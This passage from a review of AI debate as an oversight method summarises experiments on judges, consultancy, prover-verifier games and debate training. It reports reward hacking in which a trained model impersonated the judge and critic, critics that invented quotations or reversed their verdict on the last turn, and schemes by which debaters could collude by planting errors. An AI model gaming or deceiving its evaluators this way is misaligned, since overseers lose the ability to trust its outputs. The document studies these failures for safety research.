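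Choosing Bob from a different model family has a drawback for debate, because copies of the same model at least have the same knowledge. A Bob from another family may be more likely to expose a flaw it finds in Alice's argument, but less able to find one.

The paper also suggests bringing in new agents and shuffling them between groups, which makes it harder for agents to trade favours. The benefit depends on the new agents, since shuffling copies of one network among themselves would do little when each still faces another copy. If a fifth of the possible opponents are new agents that would spot and expose a particular lie, the lie has less than a 1% chance of surviving 21 debates with randomly drawn opponents.

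Developers can also change the payoffs. If Bob gains *g* for exposing a false claim and loses *l* for letting it pass, he does better by staying silent only when *v* exceeds *g* + *l*. Nobody knows *v*, so it isn't obvious how large *g* and *l* should be. If Bob's reward exceeds Alice's penalty, the pair can also gain by planting errors. For example, if Bob receives 5 for exposing an error and Alice loses only 1, the pair gains 4 each time she plants one for him to find. Copies that took turns could collect this gain indefinitely, while the debates looked successful to the judge.

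In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study such incentives for agents whose goals and abilities are both unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For instance, Bob can pretend not to see a flaw, but he can't point to a real flaw that he is unable to find. The paper's stylised examples discipline agents by scoring them against their peers and by linking their rewards so that they compete.

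*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that opposed debaters can be worse than cooperating ones for teaching a model, and that a little noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. A developer who makes debaters compete harder to prevent collusion may therefore also need a more reliable verifier.

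## Experiments with fixed models: debate, consultancy and the number of turns

Debate has helped judges most when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything, debate has often done no better than letting the judge answer alone, and adding rounds has rarely made a measurable difference. These findings come from experiments in which researchers hired people to debate, or prompted existing language models to do it, without training either for the task.

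### Debates about a story

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The judge had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story, in at most 500 characters and with one to three supporting quotes. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the quotes. Adding the arguments didn't help (71.7%). Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they distrusted the arguments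 and ignored them.

The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and quotes were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

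Judges in both experiments could look at the story. Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges and recruited stronger debaters, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Each debater could quote only 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. In 91% of debates, the judge began almost undecided, giving each side a probability between 45% and 55%. As reported earlier, judges' final accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

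GPT-4 debaters showed no advantage over GPT-4 consultants in that study. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by selecting arguments for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model call picked the most persuasive one. A program marked which quotes appeared in the story. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit.

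| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Rounds | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, people judging | 90 seconds, plus quotes | 1 | 73.3% | Not tested | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, people judging | Up to 5 minutes, plus quotes | 2 | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, people judging | Quotes only | Judge decides | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
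| Khan and colleagues, people judging | Quotes only | 3 | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models judging | Quotes only | 3 | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Much of the benefit in the last three rows arises because the judge can't read the story. Such a judge starts near chance, and every genuine quote is new evidence. A single consultant can choose quotes that favour the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants who kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In a debate, the opponent helps partly by searching the story for quotes that the first debater left out.

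Reading the story still led to more correct answers than judging a debate about it. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly when it had the full text, while judges with no help answered 48% correctly. Debate closed about three fifths of that gap.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Accuracy rose in debate because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

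### A weak baseline

Part of debate's lead over consultancy comes from how researchers set up consultancy. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Given the judge's 54% accuracy, this implies that it accepted about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy with human judges is probably a better guide to how much an opponent helps than the 22-point gap with model judges.

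Zhang and colleagues note that a person who questions a model and then decides whether to accept its answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. An AI system in ordinary use chooses its own answer, and so does the consultant in "open consultancy", which argues for the answer it would have given anyway. A judge who always accepts that answer is therefore exactly as accurate as the consultant.

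*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared open consultancy, in which a consultant argues for the answer it chooses, with debates in which one debater chose its answer and an opponent argued for the other side. The consultant persuaded the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones. If the consultant is usually right, overall accuracy can be similar in the two designs even though the judge makes different kinds of error. For training, it matters more that the judge catches wrong answers, because accepting one rewards the model for its mistake.

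### Judges who can see everything

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each. Three hid an article from the judge, five hid nothing and covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, and one used images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants for three rounds, and they tested four models as the judge.

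Debate beat consultancy with randomly assigned answers on every type of task. The comparison with a judge who simply answered the question was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
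| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On the image task, the only judge that could see images did no better with a debate than without one. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

The middle two judges are the most relevant to oversight. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Developers had also tuned all four models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may have been unfamiliar. These models are several generations old, and the 2026 experiments used much stronger ones.

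### When a weak judge benefits

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge whether a stronger model's answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed answer.

In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer, and in debate a copy of the model also acted as critic. The critic could agree with the answer and both sides could win, so the debate wasn't the strictly opposed game that the theorems analyse. Each format had two rounds of speeches after the answer.

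The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything can't score above 0.5, however often the model is right. The table gives changes in hundredths of this score. Its last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate | Judge's own checking, consultancy | Judge's own checking, debate |
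|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion rather than test it. Either failure could explain the missing benefit, but they occurred together in both pairs, so five pairs aren't enough to separate their effects. The experiment could also have missed a gain of three to five points in the last two pairs.

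Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller with a stronger judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the first pair with the 122B model, the judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The advantage also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to be sceptical of the answer's defender, and a simpler version without this advice roughly halved the advantage, again by improving consultancy.

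In these experiments, an opponent can help even when the judge sees the whole problem, as long as the opponent notices errors that the judge would miss. Catching such errors is closer to the purpose of debate than finding a quote in a story hidden from the judge. But a program can check the answers to these tasks, and we don't yet know whether the same holds for a research proposal or a policy report.

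### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on the same debates. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges had to decide, for example, whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s supported exploratory research or restricted an existing market.

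About half of the human judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Nothing was hidden from the judges, who differed from the debaters only in what they knew and how well they could reason. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment.

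Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate result is encouraging because the knowledge gap was not artificial. It is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages also imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

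The model judges started much higher, and debate helped only one of them clearly:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Improved |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Got worse |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the models' training data already contained most of the facts, which left debate little to add. In other tests, they instructed each model to hold a true belief about the topic in half of the cases and a false one in the other half. Across all these cases, debate clearly improved accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but not for the other commercial models. Debate may mainly supply information that the judge lacks, which would reconcile the human and model results, but people and models differ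 in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

The results for the smallest model show that a judge can be much less accurate after hearing both sides than before, so developers can't assume that a small model can stand in for human judges in oversight.

### Two consultants who can't see each other

Debate uses twice as many provers as consultancy, so perhaps adding any second prover would help. Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this on the programming problems. Two consultants each wrote a program and defended it without seeing the other's work, and the judge decided separately whether each program was correct.

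| Judge | Problems | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 973 | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021, not significant |
| Qwen3-4B | 952 | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056, significant |

For the larger judge, the result is consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of 5.6 points, which is still well below the 14 points gained by adding a critic. The smaller judge did worse with two consultants, though its loss in plain accuracy was only 2.4 points and could have been chance. A second consultant adds advocacy but no criticism, which may be enough to mislead a weak judge.

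Elasky and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the theorems on isolated provers. In those theorems, the verifier catches a lie by asking Dan a question it has already asked Carol. In the experiment, the judge asked no questions and never compared the two accounts. The consultants also defended different claims, since each had written its own program. The procedure wouldn't reveal a mistake that both programs shared, and a difference between the programs wouldn't show that either consultant was lying.

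A closer test would have two copies of a model defend the same claim about a hidden story. The judge could ask the first copy who was in each of ten scenes, then ask the second about one scene chosen at random. If the first copy changed its account of a single scene to support a lie, the second would have at least a one in ten chance of contradicting it, and repeated tests would expose the change. The judge would also need to check that the answers supported the claim, because the copies could agree on a false account in advance.

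### One round or several

In theory, each extra turn between opposed debaters lets the judge settle harder kinds of problems, while a few extra questions to a single consultant don't. Experiments with fixed models have found that extra turns have little effect in either setting.

Adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment. Kenton and colleagues cut both debate and consultancy from three rounds to one and found no significant change. They report that Khan and colleagues found the same on QuALITY. With 128 questions per task, though, a gain of a few points on a single task would have been hard to detect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy after one-turn and two-turn debates, even with debaters trained for the task.

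Elasky and colleagues measured the effect of the critic's opening separately from that of the later turns. For the first Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.661 when it saw only the answer, 0.846 when it also saw the critic's opening position, and 0.833 when it saw the full debate. For all three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

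More rounds did help in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A critic and a defender argued about whether a chatbot's response to a harmful request was unsafe, and a judge gave the verdict. All three roles used the same small model, Qwen3-14B, and no information was hidden. The benchmark contained 11,100 responses labelled by people. Lin and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts agreed with those labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

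| Maximum rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement. Agreement peaks at three rounds and then falls. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and accumulated errors in longer debates, but it is only 0.011 and the figures have no error bars. The round counts are also maximums. A debate ended early if the two sides agreed or began to repeat themselves, so some of the "five-round" debates would have been much shorter.

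An average can also hide individual debates that ended too soon. Michael and colleagues let judges stop at any time but penalized them slightly for each extra round. For a judge who gave the right answer a probability of 80%, another round was worth the penalty only if it raised this to about 83%. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's final line of reasoning. This supports Irving and colleagues' rule that a debate should continue until a debater resigns. However, it isn't a controlled comparison, because we don't know what those judges would have decided after another round.

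The evidence on who should speak last is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates in which both sides wrote simultaneously and debates in which Bob replied to Alice within each round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that taking turns favoured the second speaker. Their questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so they could measure which side won but not whether the judge was right.

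Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues saw no improvement when judges could question the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in a preliminary test. Judges in these experiments ask whatever comes to mind, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof asks random questions that are likely to expose a false claim.

### Discussion that aims at agreement

Researchers also use the term "multi-agent debate" for discussions in which several models exchange answers and try to agree. The models in these discussions don't have opposed goals, and there is often no judge, so the results provide little evidence about debate as an oversight method.

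Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied groups of two weaker models and one stronger one. The models responded in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote then decided the group's answer. In an earlier pilot study, accuracy and agreement had largely levelled off by the fourth round. This plateau resembles the one in Lin and colleagues' experiment but has a simpler explanation, since models that already agree are unlikely to change their answers.

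Speaking order also had a different effect in consensus discussions. The first speaker influenced the group's answer most, and groups were less accurate when the strongest model spoke last. In Carro and colleagues' debates about matters of opinion, the second speaker had the advantage. Later speakers in a consensus discussion can adopt what they have heard, while a debate opponent has to attack it.

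Judges can hold such discussions among themselves after a debate. In the experiment that compared human and model judges, Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 false beliefs, then had panels of three copies discuss each case until they agreed. The discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. For human judges, combining separate votes weighted by confidence worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

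### What a flat curve can show

The theorems on rounds assume perfect play on problems of growing size, while the experiments use a fixed set of questions and players who make mistakes. Accuracy can therefore be the same with three rounds as with one without contradicting any theorem.

Some questions need only one reply. For example, the claim that a program gives the right output for every valid input is false if the program fails on even one. Once the critic names that input and the judge checks it, further turns add nothing. For problems of this kind, the theory predicts what Elasky and colleagues found.

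Other questions need far more than three rounds. In the dispute over how many primes there are below 2²⁰, each challenge halves the range in question. Three challenges leave the judge with 131,072 numbers, while 15 leave 32, which a person could check by hand. Accuracy might stay flat for most of the debate and rise sharply near the end, so an experiment that compared one round with three would miss the rise.

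Judge accuracy that rises and then falls as rounds are added doesn't contradict the theorems either. Suppose that in each round the honest debater has a 60% chance of exposing a flaw that is still hidden, and that each round also has a 3% chance of permanently confusing the judge. The judge then reaches the right verdict 58% of the time after one round, 79% after two, 85% after three, 86% after four and 85% after five. The peak depends entirely on the players' mistakes, and the theorems assume that players make none.

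Experiments with fixed models are better suited to testing those assumptions. Debate relies on an opponent who can find the false step and a judge who checks it. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check, and did its own checking for only 31% of its correct verdicts in debate. In Michael and colleagues' study, the opponent sometimes fell short, because some honest debaters missed evidence. On harder questions, even a skilled opponent may face an obfuscated argument whose flaw neither side can find.

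Nobody has trained these models to find the most effective lies, either. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had already trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers.

To test the prediction about rounds, researchers would need questions whose difficulty they could control. They could prepare disputes that take one, four or 16 challenges to settle, and run each kind under several limits on the number of rounds. If the theory describes real debates, accuracy on each kind should rise at about the limit that gives the debaters enough rounds to settle the dispute. None of the experiments described here varied difficulty and length together.

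## Experiments that train the provers

The theorems assume that every prover plays as well as possible, and training provers to win comes closer to this than prompting fixed models. In the training runs so far, adding an opposed critic has usually led to better answers than training one prover against a weak judge. A third turn has helped when the judge couldn't reason at length. Only one experiment has separated its provers, and this helped modestly on one task and not at all on the other.

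### Prover-verifier games

In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed training neural networks on a prover-verifier game, modelled on interactive proofs. The game rewards the verifier for reaching the right verdict and the prover for getting claims accepted, whether or not they are true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extended the game to longer conversations and more provers.

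In Hammond and Adam-Day's main version, the scores depend on two error rates. Let *c* be the probability that the verifier rejects the true claim it handles worst, and let *s* be the probability that it accepts the false claim it handles worst. The verifier tries to minimize *c* + *s*, while the prover tries to minimize *c* − *s*. An exchange counts as a valid proof system if *c* + *s* is below 1. The total is exactly 1 for a verifier that always accepts (*c* = 0, *s* = 1), always rejects (*c* = 1, *s* = 0), or tosses a coin (*c* = *s* = 1/2).

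The verifier moves first by committing to a rule for asking questions and reaching a verdict, and the prover then chooses its best response. Soundness follows the same order, since a fixed verifier has to withstand every possible prover. If the verifier has chosen the best rule given how the prover will respond, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a proof system is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium.

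If neither side commits first, the game also has useless equilibria. Suppose the prover claims that a 600-digit number has a factor between 1,000 and 10¹⁰⁰. The verifier can't find such a factor, but could check one with a single division. If the prover always sends a blank message and the verifier rejects every claim, neither gains by changing alone. A verifier that moved first would commit to accepting the claim whenever the prover sends such a factor, which would give the prover a reason to send one.

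Gradient training can get stuck in this kind of equilibrium, because it usually makes small changes that improve each network's score against the other's current behaviour. To act as the leader, the verifier has to account for how the prover will adapt. Calculating this adaptation exactly involves a matrix with one row and one column for each of the prover's parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a prover with a billion parameters. Some approximations need less computation, but some of these may never converge.

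Training also usually minimises the average error on a set of examples instead of the worst-case error. If 99% of the examples are true claims, a verifier that accepts everything is right 99% of the time, but *s* is 1. Hammond and Adam-Day show that a low average error can be enough when similar inputs produce similar errors. This condition may not hold for computer programs, where changing one character can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

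### Training with separated provers

Hammond and Adam-Day compared five main ways of organising the conversation. The last column gives the problems that each could check with ideal players.

| Protocol | What happens before the verdict | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One prover sends one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Either a helpful or a hostile prover sends one message, and the verifier doesn't know which | MA |
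| Debate | Two provers argue for opposed answers | PSPACE |
| One prover, many rounds | The verifier questions one prover | PSPACE |
| Two separated provers | The verifier questions two allies on separate channels | NEXP |

They also designed versions that train the prover to reveal nothing beyond the answer, which doesn't change the class.

The software isolated the two allied provers by showing each only the messages in its own channel. Both received the same reward, and under the theory, they could agree on a plan and share random numbers beforehand, as in the theorems on isolated provers.

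The first task was to decide whether two graphs of 7 to 11 points were isomorphic. The training and test data contained 10,000 pairs. The verifier's network had too few layers to distinguish the graphs in some pairs by itself, but the prover's was deeper. With one prover and many rounds, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. It could pick a random point in one graph and query the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier didn't improve in debate, with two separated provers, or in the one-message game, which doesn't allow queries.

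The failure with two provers shows how far training can fall short of the theory. The verifier could have done well by ignoring one prover and using the successful one-prover method. Hammond and Adam-Day think the extra prover made this strategy harder to learn.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. For each of 4,877 programming problems, the data contained one correct solution written by a person and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned each model for eight rounds on the conversations in which it had received a reward.

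Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one prover and questioning two separated provers gave the largest gains in accuracy, around 11% each. To look for persistent mistakes, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases where the verifier was wrong every time. Two separated provers did best on this measure. However, the measure misses many serious weaknesses, because a verifier with an 80% chance of being wrong on a program will be wrong in all ten runs only about 11% of the time.

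The separation may not have caused this improvement. In the published conversations with two provers, the verifier asks each prover different questions, so it never makes the comparison that the theorems rely on to catch lies. In one conversation, the verifier asks one prover how the code builds a fraction and the other whether the order of operations could cause errors, and both vouch for the code. The second prover may have helped simply by giving the verifier more to read.

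The ranking also depended on the training method. Verifiers in debates learned to reject too many programs, perhaps because it is easier to argue that one line contains a bug than that no line does. Training only on correct verdicts made this worse. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some conversations, starting at 80% and steadily decreasing to none. This reduced persistent mistakes in every protocol, especially debate, and made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. Part of the original 11% gain may therefore reflect a poorly trained baseline.

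Neither task used the more advanced training methods that the theory calls for. When Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) presented *Neural Interactive Proofs* at a conference, they said that training algorithms still needed much improvement.

### Training a critic alongside the prover

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on Anil's one-message game. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from debate training, after a 2023 attempt had found no significant improvement. Those debates were about stories, and the researchers assigned each debater an answer. In newer experiments the prover chooses its own answer, so researchers can measure whether training improves the answers.

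*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) studied what happens when a model trains against a weaker judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human raters. Reward hacking occurs when the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed fixed, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. A debate ran as follows:

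1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, who is the same network with different instructions, criticises it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. In the three-turn version, Alice replies to the criticism.
4. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour her, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or Bob. The judge's own analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, she still took shortcuts, but she didn't impersonate the judge or Bob late in training, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

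Alice's solutions peaked at 72.6% accuracy without Bob and 74.7% with him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Staying near the peak matters more than this small gain, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and about half of each batch trained Bob instead of Alice. Slower training could delay reward hacking, though it wouldn't obviously raise peak accuracy.

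### One, two and three turns

Kenton and colleagues expected extra turns to help more if the judge couldn't solve the problems itself. The standard judge could solve about two thirds of them. To weaken it, they turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

| Judge | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Alice fools the judge and her accuracy falls | Judge stays reliable for much longer | No advantage over two turns in preliminary runs |
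| Weakened | Least reliable judge, lowest accuracy | In between | Most reliable judge, highest accuracy |

Alice was nearly as accurate with three turns under the weakened judge as with two turns under the standard judge. An extra turn can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness.

In two-turn debates, Bob often bluffed the weakened judge by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. The judge paid more attention to the mathematical details after Alice's reply, which seems to be why the third turn helped. This benefit differs from the one that the theorems on rounds describe, because the problems were no harder in the longer debates.

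But Alice learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob rather than calm corrections. Kenton and colleagues call the better judgements a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but say the behaviour the models learned in those turns was "not what we would have hoped for".

In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's conduct matters less than it might seem. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob may exaggerate or even lie as long as this makes her answers better. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt. This is reasonable if Bob's dishonesty doesn't carry over to Alice's first answer, but both roles share one set of weights, so training Bob to invent quotations could change how the network behaves elsewhere. The experiment didn't test for that.

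In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate and caused Alice's accuracy to collapse. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this kind of judge hacking by default. A limit of 150 words prevents it, but may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

### A critic with the last word

In another experiment, debate training improved the answers but made the judge less reliable. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They tried debates of two turns and four turns, with the critic speaking last in both. Both versions produced more accurate solutions than training a single consultant, but less accurate ones than training on the true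 answers.

Meanwhile, the judge in the four-turn version rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call a solution correct in its first reply, then call it incorrect in its final turn, when the other side could no longer respond. Wells and colleagues attribute this to the critic having the last word and to the lack of any reward for honesty. In Kenton and colleagues' three-turn version, Alice spoke last. If the same side always starts, an even number of turns gives the other side the last word, so a comparison of two turns with three also changes who speaks last.

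Solutions can improve under a failing judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then receive four times as much reward on average, so training favours them. This advantage disappears if the critic persuades the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions equally often. Wells and colleagues report results from a single random seed, so their results don't show how often training would turn out this way.

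When the team also used the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the critic still learned the same tactics, but more slowly, and debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy. This judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training.

### Does the critic need training?

Much of the benefit may come from having any critic at all. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Arcadia Alignment, approximates training by generating many responses and selecting those that do best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This let the researchers strengthen one side at a time without changing any weights.

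On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also raised accuracy on visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs written for the checker Lean. Because the judge gave its verdict in a single token, with no room to reason, the gains from rebuttals resemble those Kenton and colleagues found with their weakened judge. Selecting the strongest critiques made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

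Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. Both results could be right. Training can teach Alice a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. She can't learn such a trick when the experiment only selects the best of several answers to one question. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from stronger critiques.

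Provers may learn tricks that persuade the judge on every question more easily than they learn the task itself. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth of their training problems, the provers' skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than their mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

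Early results for prover-estimator debate are worse. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B models to play it on questions about long stories. They updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth, following the theoretical recommendation to let the estimator adapt first. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing, much like the prover with the blank messages.

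Guan and Hou argue that gradient training doesn't reliably find the equilibrium that the theory describes, so scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their experiment can't separate the effects of scale and training well. Their one-billion-parameter model may be too small to break down an argument about a story, and it sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, whereas the theorem uses a zero-sum score.

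### Strategies that training didn't find

Finding a way to cheat in a training run doesn't rule out a better one. Kenton and colleagues tested whether their debaters had stopped improving by pitting versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the run and Alice after about 40%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. This suggests that the run had settled, at least against nearby versions of each player.

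Other results from the same study show that training hadn't settled on best play. Bob had a much stronger strategy available if he could write more words. When the researchers trained him on the true labels, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from. An honest critic can therefore tell that a solution is wrong and still lose, even on problems where it is capable of finding the mistake.

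Testing a trained verifier against more provers can likewise raise the estimate of its soundness error, but can't provide an upper bound like the one proved for the graph protocol.

These runs also don't show that larger models would learn the same strategies. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve about 67% of new problems, and the best model trained by debate solved about 75%. A much stronger Alice might write obfuscated arguments, and a much stronger Bob might fool the judge within 150 words. The judge and debaters also had similar training, which a human judge and a superhuman system would not.

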